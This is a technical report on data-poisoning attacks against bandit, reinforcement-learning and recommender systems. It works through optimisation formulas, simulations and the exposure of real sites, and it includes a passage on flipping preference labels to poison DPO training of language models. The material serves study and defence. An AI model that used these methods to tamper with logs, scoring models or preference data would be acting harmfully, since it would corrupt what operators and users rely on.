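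In the earlier two-article example, each article was shown nine times, with one click on A and six on B. With σ = ½, the attacker again needs six flips against epsilon-greedy. Against Thompson sampling with δ = 0.05, A must lead by 0.39, which takes nine flips. In a log a hundred times as large, the required lead falls to 0.04. The randomness in Thompson sampling therefore protects a site mainly while its log is short.

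The same step works for a bandit with contexts, although Liu and Shroff did not take it. Linear Thompson sampling draws each arm's score for x* from a bell curve centered on x*ᵀθ̂_a, with a standard deviation proportional to ‖x*‖_{V_a⁻¹}. The required lead is then z times a quantity that depends on the logged contexts but not the rewards, so the constraints stay linear and the attack is again a quadratic program. It fails only if the log has no relevant data on either the target or some rival, because the two then have identical bell curves and the target can beat that rival only half the time. For an epsilon-greedy site with the same linear model, the attacker deletes the bonuses from the original program.

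### A thousand simulated attacks

Liu and Shroff tested the three attacks in 1,000 trials with five arms. The target arm's true average reward was 0, and they drew the other four averages at random between 0 and 1. In each trial they ran the bandit for 1,000 rounds with noise of σ = 0.1, then poisoned its log with a margin of 0.001 and, for Thompson sampling, δ = 0.05. Every attack succeeded. The effort ratio stayed below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling. The median in the 2018 simulation with contexts was 26%.

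The main reason is probably that the bandit chose the arms in this log itself and had learned to avoid the target. In 2018, every arm had around 200 of the 1,000 records. The epsilon-greedy bandit here made a random choice with probability 1/t in round t, or about 7.5 random choices in 1,000 rounds, and only one or two of those would land on the target. If one good arm fills nearly the whole log and the target has m records, lifting the target to the good arm's level gives an effort ratio of about √(m/1000), which is 3% for one record and 10% for ten.

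UCB's ratio is lower still because UCB always shows the arm with the highest score, which brings the scores close together. After 1,000 rounds, an arm shown only once has a bonus of 0.79, while the best of the four rivals has an average reward of about 0.8, so the target's score is nearly high enough before the attack.

These results support the earlier suggestion that a site running a bandit is easier to attack than Yahoo's randomly assigned log. They also show that the effort ratio is a poor measure of stealth. A ratio of 3% can mean that the attack raised a single reward from 0 to 0.8, a change of eight times the standard deviation of the noise. An operator who looked at that record would find it very odd, though in a click log the equivalent change would be one ordinary click.

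The effort ratio reported for Thompson sampling may be too low. Liu and Shroff's printed formula centers the bell curve on the average reward divided by σ², which puts σ³ in the constraint where the standard formula has σ. With σ = 0.1, this makes the required lead a hundred times smaller. If their simulation used the printed formula, switching to the standard one would raise the effort ratio on the same log, probably by a percentage point or less.

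### From one choice to a whole policy

Reinforcement learning deals with problems in which each action changes the situation the learner faces next, as it does for a robot or a game player. A news site's choice of article, by contrast, does not affect who visits next. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, or state, and the learner looks for one that maximizes the total reward over time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

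In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) extended the attack to learners that derive a policy from a stored log. Each record holds a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r and the next state s′. The attacker again changes only the rewards, but the target is now a whole policy π, which sets the action in every state.

Their first victim keeps a table with an entry for each state and action. It estimates each reward as the average of the logged ones, and the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching s′ as the share of records in which that happened. It then finds the policy that would be best if these estimates were exactly right. The attacker solves

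minimize ‖r − r⁰‖

subject to R(s,a) = the average edited reward for action a in state s

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) Q(s′, π(s′)) for every s and a

Q(s,π(s)) ≥ ε + Q(s,a) for every s and every a ≠ π(s)

where r⁰ is the list of original rewards. Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterward. It does the job that the UCB score does in a bandit.

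Under optimal behavior, the equation for Q includes the highest Q in the next state, and that maximum would make the equation nonlinear. The attacker replaces it with the Q of the target policy's action. The last constraint guarantees that this action is the best one, so the replacement is correct for any solution. All the constraints are then linear, because the attacker does not change the transitions and P is fixed. With γ = 0, the program splits into a separate epsilon-greedy attack for each state.

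A solution always exists if every action appears at least once in every state in the log. The attacker can set every reward for a target action to (1 − γ)ε and every other reward to −γε. Each target action then has a Q of ε, and every other action has a Q of 0. An attacker limited to rewards of 0 and 1 can give 1 to every target action and 0 to the rest, which produces a lead of exactly 1. This variant, which is not in the 2019 paper, shows that requiring valid clicks doesn't rule out the attack here, since this learner has no exploration bonus.

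Ma, Sun and colleagues also proved lower and upper limits on the size of the smallest change an attacker needs. Let D be the largest amount by which the target policy falls short of the margin in any state, measured in Q on the original log. For a log of T records in which the rarest combination of state and action appears m times, the norm of the smallest change lies between ½(1 − γ)D√m and ½(1 + γ)D√T. An attacker can calculate both limits without solving the program. As with bandits, the norm grows at most with the square root of the number of records.

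A small example has two states and two actions, "stay", which earns 1, and "move", which earns 0. The log has one record for each of the four state-action pairs. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 1, the bounds on the norm of the smallest attack are 0.1 and 3.8. The smallest attack that makes the learner always move swaps the rewards, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0, and has a norm of 2.

### Mazes and a vehicle

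Three larger experiments followed. In the first, a maze, the learner lost 1 point on each ordinary square and 10 on each gray one, and the attacker wanted it to take a different route to the goal than usual. In a second maze, the learner normally went to a nearby goal worth 1 point, and the attacker wanted it to take a longer path to a goal worth 2. In the third, the learner steered a simulated vehicle. All the attacks succeeded. The researchers ran each attack twice, first minimizing the Euclidean norm and then the 1-norm. The last row of the table gives the number of rewards changed in the 1-norm runs.

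| | Maze with one goal | Maze with two goals | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm of the change | 2.64 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Euclidean norm of the original rewards | 21.61 | 11.09 | 112.94 |
| Effort ratio | 12% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Rewards changed with the 1-norm | 1 | 12 of 124 | 10 of 400 |

In the first maze, changing one reward redirected the entire route. The attacker added 3.27 to the reward for one action at the goal, where the learner stays forever once it arrives. Because the learner could now collect that bonus repeatedly, it was worth arriving sooner by a shorter path, even with two penalties of 10 points. A bandit has no equivalent, because a reward in its log affects only the estimates of the arms, not what happens later.

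The effort ratios are hard to compare across these tasks because they depend on the size of the rewards. Adding 100 to every reward in a log would not affect the best policy or the necessary change, but it would make the ratio much smaller. The vehicle's ratio of 0.6% is low partly because its rewards are large, about 5.6 in typical size, compared with a typical alteration of about 0.04.

The vehicle experiment comes closest to a contextual bandit because the learner fits a single reward formula for all states, whereas the maze learner keeps separate table entries for each state and infers nothing about one state from the rewards in another. The vehicle's state consists of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The learner is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that assumes the next state is a linear function of the current state and the force applied, and that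 minimizes a quadratic loss. It estimated both the motion and the loss from 400 records of random driving. Starting from (1, 1), its original policy drove the vehicle to (0, 0). After the attack, it drove the vehicle close to (0, 1).

Sharing one formula limits the attacker to policies that are optimal for some quadratic loss, so the researchers first wrote down a loss with the new destination and then used its best policy as the target. The attack is also no longer a quadratic program, because the estimated loss has to be bowl-shaped, which is a condition on whole matrices. But once the attacker fixes the target policy, the equations connecting it to the loss become linear. The researchers then tightened the constraints slightly to make the problem convex, so their attack may be larger than the smallest possible one.

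The test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also covers learners with shared weights, but their attacker edits rewards during learning, for example inside an untrusted simulator. The test therefore does not directly show whether poisoning a stored log would work against such learners.

The 2019 experiments used a learner that does not adjust its estimates for uncertainty. Newer algorithms for stored data are less likely to choose actions that rarely appear in the log. According to *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these algorithms still assume clean data, which leaves them very vulnerable to poisoning. The paper also criticizes earlier attacks as inefficient because they use random or uniform noise. That criticism does not apply to the 2019 attack on table-based learners, because that attack finds the smallest change that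 meets its constraints.

### Altering the model that assigns the rewards

Researchers also use bandits to compare AI systems, such as image generators. Each arm is a generator, and choosing an arm means taking one of its images. A separate scoring model rates the image, and the rating is the reward. Generating images takes a lot of computation, so researchers often run the bandit on a stored collection of images. The log contains no rewards until the scoring model rates the images, and many people download that model from a public site.

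Hosseini and colleagues studied an attacker who can read the stored images and alter the scoring model before the bandit runs. This setting has no contexts. The model uses a list of d numbers for each image, but they describe the image and not a visitor.

Suppose the model gives an image with description z the score wᵀz, where w is its list of weights. The attacker replaces w with w + v and wants v to be as small as possible. In the most ambitious version, the attacker writes down in advance which arm the bandit should choose in every round. This plan determines which images the bandit will have seen by any round t, so the attacker can calculate the average description z̄_a(t) of arm a's images and its exploration bonus b_a(t). The program is

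minimize ‖v‖²

subject to (w + v)ᵀ(z̄_a(t) − z̄_j(t)) > b_j(t) − b_a(t)

for every round t after each arm has had one turn, where a is the planned arm and j is any other. (Their code adds a margin of 0.000001.) The constraints are linear in v, as they were in the reward changes, but there are only d unknowns however long the log is. A change to one weight alters the scores of all the images at once.

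For T rounds and K arms, the program has (T − K)(K − 1) constraints, or 194 for 100 rounds and three arms. Hosseini and colleagues state that if d exceeds this number and the images vary in every direction, an attack exists with probability 1. Their proof assumes that the constraints are linearly independent. This assumption fails in a long run with three or more arms, because all the constraints come from at most T images, so at most T of them can be independent.

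The conclusion still holds, but by this report's argument rather than the paper's. If the descriptions of the images are linearly independent, which requires d to be at least about T, the attacker can choose v to give each image any desired score. An arm's average changes only when the bandit chooses that arm, and the attacker can set the new average freely. To make the bandit follow the plan, the attacker gives higher averages to arms whose next turn comes sooner, with gaps large enough to outweigh the bonuses. About 100 dimensions are therefore enough for 100 rounds, regardless of the number of arms.

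The paper also gives a bound on the size of the attack:

‖v‖ ≤ a constant × √(T³ ln T · ln d / (K·d))

For a fixed number of rounds and arms, the necessary change falls roughly like d^(−1/2), so quadrupling the number of dimensions halves it. The bound assumes that d is at least KT and that the numbers describing an image are independent and have variance 1. It also assumes that w and each arm's average description have norm 1, and that the best arm's average score is 1 and every other arm's is 0.

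The proof again relies on independent constraints, but there is a simple reason to expect the same rate. Under these assumptions, a description has a norm of about √d, and the descriptions of different images are nearly at right angles to each other. Changing the images' scores by the amounts in c therefore requires a v with a norm of about ‖c‖/√d. In real images many features vary together, so the effective number of dimensions may be much smaller than d.

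### Tests on image scorers

Hosseini and colleagues tested two public scoring models. ImageReward rates how well an image matches the request it was made from, and the LAION aesthetic predictor rates how attractive it is. The arms were five image generators, including three versions of Stable Diffusion. For each of 30 requests, the researchers made images with random seeds from 1 to 100. They altered only a small part of each scoring model's weights.

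These models are neural networks, so their scores are not linear in the weights. But a linear approximation is close for small changes to a wide network, and the attacker can use it in the same program. In a separate test on synthetic data, the attack worked every time when the network's hidden layer had more than 750 units.

The full plan has many constraints, so for the image tests the researchers used a method with fewer, which only keeps the bandit away from the best arm. It goes through the rounds in order and adds a constraint only when the bandit is about to choose that arm, so that the bandit chooses the runner-up instead. In simulations, the number of constraints grew roughly like log T. For about 80% of requests, the attack's success rate was between 90% and 100%. In one example, the bandit chose Stable Diffusion 3 as the most attractive generator before the attack and Openjourney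 after it.

The success rate was about 25% with no change to the weights and stayed near 25% with random changes, however large they were. The first figure suggests that the success rate measures how often the bandit does not choose the best arm. Under the theory's assumptions, a random v of norm 0.3 in 1,000 dimensions moves an arm's true average score by only about 0.01. The calculated attack can be so small because it exploits chance patterns in the particular images the bandit will see, in the order it will see them.

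Because the attack depends on the order of the log, the operator can try to defend against it by shuffling the stored images before running the bandit, so that the averages in each round differ from those the attacker used. In simulations with a linear scoring model, shuffling a quarter of the log reduced the attack's success rate considerably, and shuffling three quarters reduced it further. Hosseini and colleagues call this only a partial defense. They did not test an attacker who expects shuffling and looks for a v that works for many orders.

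Shuffling the logged records would not stop the attacks on rewards, because ridge regression sums over its records and the simpler bandits average theirs, and neither result depends on the order.

In simulations with 1,000 dimensions, the attack also succeeded every time against two bandits designed to tolerate corrupted rewards, with changes of norm about 0.3 and 0.2. One likely reason is that such algorithms are designed to handle a limited amount of corruption in the rewards, whereas an altered scoring model can shift every reward slightly.

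Hosseini and colleagues consider their attacker more realistic than one who needs access to the server while the bandit runs. Publishing an altered model is easier, but the attacker still has to know which images are in the log and in what order the bandit will read them. That is plausible for a public test collection and much less so for a company's private one.

### Flipped preference labels

Developers often train language models on stored comparisons, where a person has marked the better of two answers to a prompt. The label-flipping attack by Yang and colleagues targets Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly to fit these comparisons. In a simplified model whose preferences depend linearly on features of the prompt and answer, each flip has the same effect on training whatever the current weights are, and the effects add up, as in the bandit attack. But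 choosing which labels to flip is a combinatorial problem. The prompt is a kind of context, but the attack targets the model's behavior on all prompts.

Yang and colleagues proved that some attacks need more flips than the attacker can make, and built two approximate methods for the rest. On 50 real comparisons, both methods found all seven flips the researchers had planted. This guaranteed that a short solution existed, so the test does not show how many flips a freely chosen goal would take. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the faster method to test defenses. It also tries targets partway to the chosen weights, because a fixed number of flips may not reach the weights themselves. In a full neural network, a flip's effect changes with the weights, so the sum of these effects describes the attack only near the chosen weights and no longer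 guarantees that training will end there.

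## Can an outsider succeed by adding fake interactions?

Editing logged rewards requires access to the site's back end. Someone without that access can still add invented records, called fake interactions, by using the site, because it logs what every visitor does. The attacker can't change or remove genuine records, and each fake reward has to be one the site could have recorded, such as a click or a non-click. The attack is measured by the number of fake interactions it uses.

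### Added records also change the exploration bonus

Editing a logged reward changes only the arm's estimated reward, but adding a fake interaction also increases the number of times the arm appears to have been shown, which shrinks its exploration bonus. Fake non-clicks on a rival therefore lower both parts of its UCB score, while fake clicks on the target raise its estimate but lower its bonus.

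Adding records can take fewer changes than editing them. In the earlier example, where an article with 99 showings to politics readers outscored one with 9,999, an attacker had to flip about 1,030 rewards to reverse the order. Adding 337 fake politics readers who see the little-shown article and don't click also reverses it, because the article's estimate falls from 0.09 to 0.02 and its bonus from 0.24 to 0.11.

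In the smaller example, politics readers had seen articles A and B nine times each, with one click on A and six on B. Six flips put A first by the required margin of 0.01. Reaching the same margin by adding records takes at least ten, for instance ten non-clicks on B. Adding only fake clicks on A never works. With LinUCB's α of 2.36, B's score is 1.35, while A's starts at 0.85, peaks at 1.15 after 48 fake clicks, and then falls toward 1 as the exploration bonus shrinks.

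Adding records also removes the obstacle in Theorem 1, because the attacker can supply information about the target context if the log has none. Enough fake visitors with that context push the target's score toward 1 and every rival's toward 0, so some attack works for any context except the origin and any margin below 1.

All this assumes that the attacker can choose which article a fake visitor responds to. Anyone can rate any product on a review site, but a visitor to a news site can only click on what the site shows. In the smaller example, a UCB site shows B to every politics reader until it retrains, so ten fake readers could supply the ten non-clicks by ignoring B. The attacker would need more fake readers if genuine readers kept clicking on B in the meantime. Adding fake clicks on an article that the site rarely shows is harder. With 20 articles and MSN's exploration rate of 33%,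 a fake visitor would see the target about once in 61 visits.

### Fake interactions while the bandit runs

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies bandits without contexts. The attacker can add a fake record for any arm at any time while the system is running.

Against UCB, the attacker waits until the system has shown a rival a set number of times, then adds enough records with the lowest reward to bring the rival's average reward below the target's by a safety margin. The paper proves that UCB then avoids the rival for a time that grows exponentially with the rival's number of records. During that time, the rival gets no genuine rewards that could restore its average. The number of fake interactions needed therefore grows only like log T over T rounds.

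Zeng and colleagues tested this on ten films from MovieLens over a million rounds, with the least popular film as the target. UCB chose that film 99.68% of the time. With the paper's settings, 346 fake records are enough to stop UCB from choosing a rival for a million rounds, so the attacker waits for 346 showings of each of the nine rivals. Those 3,114 showings account for nearly all of the remaining 0.32%. Adding the records in batches of at most ten per film, with pauses between batches, worked equally well. When the same number of records was added at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time.

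The method needs a target whose average reward is well above the lowest possible reward, since otherwise no valid reward can bring a rival's average below the target's. Under the main theorem, with the experiment's settings, the target's average would have to exceed the minimum by 5.7, which is impossible for clicks. The paper also gives a weaker condition, which compares the target's estimated average at the time of the attack with the lowest possible reward. Clicks can satisfy this weaker condition, but a film that almost nobody likes would fail both.

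### One attack before launch

In October 2026, two of the same researchers and three others published an attack that works on such unpopular targets and does not need continued access. *Beyond Reward Suppression* attacks a bandit with a warm start, which begins with a stored log instead of no data. The attacker adds fake interactions to this log once, before launch, and all later feedback is genuine. The attacker can read the log and knows the algorithm and the total number of rounds T. The goal is to make UCB choose the target in every round after launch, with high probability. This bandit has no contexts either, so it makes the same choice for everyone.

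The warm-start bandit updates its estimates after every round, so the attack has to keep the target ahead until the end despite genuine feedback. On a site that retrains nightly, however, an attacker who wants one day of recommendations can ignore the next day's clicks.

Fake clicks lose their effect over time under these conditions. Suppose the attacker adds n fake clicks to an article that no genuine visitor ever clicks. After the site has shown the article to genuine visitors T times, its average click rate is n/(n + T), or about n/T when n is much smaller than T. The attack speeds up this decline because it makes the site show the article in every round.

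Fake non-clicks on a rival have a longer-lasting effect than fake clicks on the target, because a suppressed rival is not shown and so collects no genuine clicks to offset them. But each fake non-click affects only one rival, while a fake click on the target helps it against all of them. The attacker also needs many records for each rival, because even a rival with only non-clicks keeps its exploration bonus.

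Honest mistakes in the starting data can last just as long. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-armed example in which the starting data put the second arm Δ/2 behind the first, but live feedback would put it Δ/2 ahead. After on the order of 1/Δ³ starting examples, UCB does not try the better arm for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with 1/Δ.

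### Balancing praise and criticism

As with edited rewards, the size of the smallest successful attack depends on one number, the level ρ that the target's average reward has to stay above for all T rounds. Rewards range from 0 to 1. If genuine visitors almost never click on the target, the attacker needs about ρT fake clicks.

The attacker also has to keep each rival's score below that level. If nearly all of a rival's N records are non-clicks, its score is roughly its bonus, 3σ√(ln T/N), where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The bonus stays below ρ if N is at least 9σ² ln T/ρ². With K − 1 rivals, the total number of fake interactions is about

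C(ρ) = ρT + 9σ²(K − 1) ln T / ρ²

A higher ρ requires more clicks on the target but fewer non-clicks on its rivals. The total is smallest at

ρ = (18σ²(K − 1) ln T / T)^{1/3}

Near this point, raising ρ by 1% increases the first cost by 1% and reduces the second by about 2%. These changes cancel only if the first cost is twice the second. The attacker therefore spends two thirds of the fake interactions on promoting the target and one third on suppressing all the rivals together. The total is

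Λ = 3 · (9σ²(K − 1)T² ln T / 4)^{1/3}

which grows like T^{2/3}(K ln T)^{1/3}.

With ten arms, a million rounds and σ = ½, ρ is 0.082. The attacker adds about 82,000 clicks to the target and 41,000 non-clicks to the rivals, or about 4,600 to each rival. The total of about 124,000 fake interactions is 12% of the number of rounds. With 100 million rounds, the total rises to about 2.9 million, but its share falls to 2.9%.

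*Beyond Reward Suppression* also proves that no attack of this kind can do substantially better when T is large. The argument looks at the last round, by which time almost all of the target's records are genuine. Let n be the number of fake interactions on the target, M the number on all rivals together, and ρ the target's score in that round. Then n must be at least about ρT, and M at least about 9σ²(K − 1) ln T/ρ². Multiplying n² by M cancels ρ:

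n²M ≥ 9σ²(K − 1)T² ln T

For a given value of n²M, the sum n + M is smallest when n = 2M, where it equals Λ. Any attack with n + M close to this minimum must therefore have n close to 2M.

### When the 2:1 split applies

These results require the target's true average reward to be close to the lowest possible reward, with a gap that is small compared with (K ln T/T)^{1/3}. That bound is 0.05 in the example with ten arms and a million rounds. Yahoo's average click rate of about 3% is below 0.05, but not far below.

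A target with a higher true average needs fewer fake interactions, because its genuine clicks help keep its average up. If the attacker could rely on a true average of 0.5, one fake click on the target and about 120 fake non-clicks on each rival would be enough. That is about 1,100 fake interactions instead of 124,000, and the number then grows only like K ln T. But the attacker needs enough genuine records to be confident of that average. Under the paper's formula, even five clicks in five showings would not be enough with these settings.

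The analysis also assumes that the log has only a few genuine records for each arm. More records shrink a rival's bonus, which helps the attacker, but they also make the rival's average harder to move. If a rival has 10,000 genuine records, 60% of them positive, the paper's formula gives about 77,000 fake non-clicks for that rival alone, compared with about 4,000 if it has five genuine records at the same level ρ. How the best attack changes with a larger log is an open question.

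### Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy

The paper's attack on Thompson sampling has the same growth rate and the same 2:1 split, because the random part of each score also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Epsilon-greedy is different because no attack can stop its random exploration, so the attacker has to allow for genuine clicks on the rivals. Suppose random exploration shows each rival at most B times. Even if all B visitors click, n fake non-clicks keep the rival's average at or below B/(n + B), so the attacker needs about B/ρ of them. The total cost is then about

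ρT + (K − 1)B/ρ

Raising ρ by 1% now cuts the second term by only 1%, so the total is smallest when the two terms are equal. In the paper's experiments, the exploration rate in round t is K/t once t exceeds K. With ten arms and a million rounds, B is 26 and the attack takes about 31,000 fake interactions, a quarter as many as for UCB.

The guarantee does not cover a site that keeps exploring at a constant rate, as MSN did, because the number of fake interactions needed, B, then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. With 20 articles and a rate of 33%, the same formula gives a B larger than T. That figure is pessimistic, since it assumes that every random showing of a rival leads to a click. Still, a site that explores constantly keeps collecting real feedback on suppressed articles, while one that uses UCB does not.

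### The MovieLens test

The main experiment used ratings from MovieLens-25M and counted a rating of four or more as positive. The target was *Glitter*, a film with 11 positive ratings out of 669, or 1.6%. Its rivals were the films with the most ratings. Each film started with five genuine records, and the researchers simulated new ratings using its actual share of positive ratings.

In every run, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after launch. As the number of rounds grew, the number of fake interactions approached Λ and the target's share of them approached two thirds.

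The researchers compared the warm-start attacker with one who interferes after launch, lowering the reward to the minimum whenever UCB chooses a film other than the target. After a million rounds with ten films, UCB still chose other films nearly half the time, and the post-launch attacker had changed far more rewards than the warm-start attacker had added records.

For ten films and a million rounds, the paper's exact formulas give about 127,000 fake interactions. That is few compared with the number of later rounds, but the log had only 50 genuine records, so more than 99.9% of the data the bandit started with was fake. The attack succeeds because the bandit treats all of its starting data as genuine. The paper leaves auditing and filtering to future work.

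### What a contextual version would need

Zeng and colleagues say that extending fake data injection to contextual bandits remains an open problem, and a literature search found no such attack. In 2026, Yang and colleagues listed the known attacks on linear contextual bandits. Those attacks alter rewards, contexts or the system's choice of arm, but none add records.

An attacker targeting a contextual bandit has to decide what kind of visitors to fake, and can borrow from attacks on older recommenders that compare users with one another. *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) describes *segment attacks*, in which fake profiles give high ratings to items similar to the target. The recommender then groups these profiles with genuine fans of that kind of item and recommends the target to those fans.

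For a linear bandit with one target context, the simplest choice is to give every fake visitor the context x* itself. The effect has a simple form, derived here from the formulas for ridge regression. Let e be an arm's estimate for x* and let h = x*ᵀV⁻¹x*, the square of the norm in its exploration bonus. After n fake interactions with context x* and reward r, these become

e′ = (e + nhr)/(1 + nh) and h′ = h/(1 + nh)

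The arm behaves like a context-free arm with about 1/h records. Under LinUCB, an attacker who uses only such copies can find the attack with the fewest fake interactions by trying each possible number of clicks on the target and calculating how many non-clicks must then be added for each rival.

The number 1/h can be much smaller than the arm's number of records. Suppose an arm has 200 records spread evenly over ten dimensions, and all contexts have norm 1. Those records give only about as much information on x* as 20 records of visitors exactly like the target. Twenty fake visitors with context x* would therefore count as much as all 200 genuine records in the estimate for x*.

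If a site accepts contexts of any magnitude, an attacker may do better with scaled-down copies of x* than with exact ones. Because the model is linear, a click from a fake visitor with context x*/2 suggests a reward of 2 for x*. This doesn't work with Yahoo's contexts, because their last number is always 1.

The warm-start attack would be harder to extend to a bandit with contexts. Without contexts, a suppressed rival stops collecting genuine feedback, but with them the site may keep showing the rival to other kinds of visitor. Those visitors' clicks also change the rival's estimate for x*, unless their contexts are orthogonal to x*. The effect of criticizing a rival would then fade too, so the 2:1 split might not hold. The effect of praising the target might last longer, though, because the site would show the target to fewer people.

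*Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which the starting data are biased but nobody has tampered with them. It measures the bias separately for different directions of the context space. An attacker who targets one context would create this kind of bias, concentrated in the directions that matter for x*.

*Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) is the closest existing work on fake users with contexts. In its model, a fixed share of a site's users are malicious. They can coordinate, present any context and return any reward, but the system chooses which arm they see, as on a news site. The contexts are separate categories rather than lists of numbers, so the system learns nothing about one context from data on another.

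Kwon and colleagues found that even a small share of such users can easily manipulate standard algorithms, which pool everyone's feedback without regard to who gave it. They also proved that when a share α of users is malicious, any algorithm needs on the order of min(S, A)·α²/η² interactions per user, up to logarithmic factors, to come within η of the best average reward, where S is the number of equally common contexts and A is the number of arms. If all users were honest, adding more would reduce the data needed from each, but with malicious users it does not reduce this number unless there are impractically many users.

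That limit measures how much harder malicious users make it to learn a good policy for everyone else, not how many fake accounts an attacker would need to fix a chosen article as the recommendation for one kind of visitor.

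## How exposed are working news and product recommenders?

Ma and colleagues tested their attack on a log that Yahoo collected in 2009. Whether it would work on a recommender in use today depends on how closely that system matches the attack's assumptions. Few companies publish enough detail for a comparison, but a retailer, a newspaper and a music service have published nearly enough.

The best match is a bandit at the US retailer Target. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arranges the product pages that visitors reach from search engines and social media. Its arms are 18 modules, or rows of recommendations such as "Users also Viewed", and it shows the seven with the highest scores, best first. It uses LinUCB with separate weights for each arm and λ = 1, and a click earns a reward of 1. In a live test of almost two weeks, it raised the click-through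 rate on the website by 4.9% compared with a fixed order.

Algorithms help fill nearly half of The New York Times home page, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), an article by the newspaper's staff. These algorithms often use a contextual bandit to rank stories. In 2019, Coenen described an earlier version that gave each article its own linear weights and used Thompson sampling.

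Spotify has used a contextual bandit on its home page since March 2025. The bandit chooses the balance between music and podcasts for each user, and a separate procedure then fills the page to match (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025, *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*).

| | Target | The New York Times | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bandit chooses | 7 of 18 modules, in order | Stories for one part of the home page | A mix of music and podcasts |
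| Training | Daily, on a moving window | Every 15 minutes (2019) | On two weeks of logs |
| Set of arms | Fixed | Changes through the day | Fixed |
| Model | Linear | Linear (2019) | Neural network |
| Exploration | UCB | Thompson sampling (2019) | Random, 1.5% of the time |

### Which assumptions hold?

All three systems learn from stored records, so the assumption of batch retraining holds. Training on a moving window can make an attack last longer than the single day Ma and colleagues considered. If a site retrains each night on the last 14 days, an altered record can affect 14 retrainings, although its influence changes as genuine records enter and leave the window. But an attacker who can reach only the newest day's records controls only a fraction of the data in the window. The New York Times also tuned how quickly older data lost influence on its model, which would shorten an attack.

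Target and Spotify choose from a fixed set of arms, but a newspaper keeps adding new ones. The New York Times publishes over 250 stories a day, none of which the attacker's calculation included. Under a UCB rule, a new story would probably beat the poisoned one. In the earlier news site example with α = 2.36, an article that no politics reader has seen scores 2.36 for that group, while an article with 99 showings could score at most 1.23, even if every reader had clicked on it. The site would then stop making the poisoned recommendation until it had learned about the new article. Thompson sampling would give the new article only some of the visits, but The New York Times also guarantees each story in some modules a minimum number of showings before the algorithm takes over.

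The recommenders differ most in whether they use a linear model, which the attack assumes. Target's scores have the form the attack requires, so the quadratic program applies with little change. Getting a module into the top seven takes a smaller change to the logged data than getting it into first place. However, Target can weight clicks by position to correct for fewer people scrolling to the bottom of the page. A click there then counts as more than 1, which complicates the attack because rewards no longer lie between 0 and 1. The attack is also a quadratic program for linear Thompson sampling, which The New York Times used in 2019. Nieman Lab's later account does not specify whether the newspaper's model is still linear.

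Spotify's bandit is a neural network with two hidden layers, so its estimates are not weighted sums of the logged rewards, and the program cannot compute the smallest change. Some news sites do not use a bandit. The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten uses collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar reading histories have read, according to IJNet's *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization* (2025). *ZoRRO* (2026) reports that a neural-network recommender called NRMS had the highest estimated click-through rate when the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet compared it with two alternatives over six days in November 2024.

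An attacker also has to know the algorithm and read the log. Companies reveal a lot about their algorithms. Rath and colleagues, for example, list all 24 features that describe a visit, most of them about the product and a few about the visitor's recent behavior. But they do not give the value of α or the length of the training window, and the log is private. Only an insider or an intruder is likely to have the complete knowledge that Ma and colleagues assumed.

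None of the three accounts specifies who can write to the logs or describes a step that removes suspicious clicks before training. The companies may have such a step without disclosing it, since they have good reasons to keep it secret. Large platforms do look for fraud, and Amazon says that over 12,000 employees do this work, according to RIT's *Saunders College professors co-author study on detecting fake Amazon reviews*.

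### Editors between the score and the reader

The attack also assumes that the site always shows the arm with the highest score, but on news sites, editors often prevent this. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which editors control the core of the site, algorithms personalize other parts, and rules filter out items that are too old or too specialized.

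At The New York Times, editors either pick the pool of eligible stories or set the rules that generate it, so an attacker could promote only a story already in the pool. The site can combine the bandit's ranking with the editors' view of each story's importance. Editors can then pin a story to the top. Filters also move down any story a reader has already read or seen several times, so even a perfect attack would not keep one article in front of the same reader all day.

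Aftenposten personalizes more than 90% of the positions on its front page but locks the top three. Chitrapu explains in *How NYT Wirecutter shipped a personalized newsletter in 4 weeks* that the weekly email from Wirecutter, The New York Times' product review service, draws on a pool small enough for editors to recognize every recommendation. The Times of India's system personalizes more than 1,500 stories a day, too many for editors to watch that closely. Editors helped write its moderation rules instead, according to the Online News Association's *How The Times of India Brings Real-Time Personalization*.

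Personalization makes it harder for editors to know what readers see. Journalists at The New York Times complained that they could not tell whether their own stories were on the home page, because a filter hid stories they had already read. The newspaper gave its editors automatic alerts about changes, a dashboard of nearly live statistics, and a browser extension that lists the stories in each module. An editor with these tools might notice that a weak story had suddenly become popular, but would find it harder to notice a change that affected only one kind of reader.

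The attack therefore fits Target's bandit better than it fits news sites, but that bandit arranges the retailer's own modules, and an attacker would have little reason to break into the company to move "Discover More Options" above "Seasonal". News sites offer an attacker more influence, but their changing articles, editorial rules and different algorithms make the attack calculation less reliable.

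### Why not change the recommendation directly?

Someone who can edit the log may be able to change the recommendation directly, without calculating how to poison the data. At The New York Times, an intruder with an editor's login could pin a story to the top of a module. Target's recommender reads its weights from stored files, so anyone able to replace those files could change its recommendations without waiting for the next retraining. On this view, the 2018 attack adds nothing, because anyone with the access it requires could already change the recommendation.

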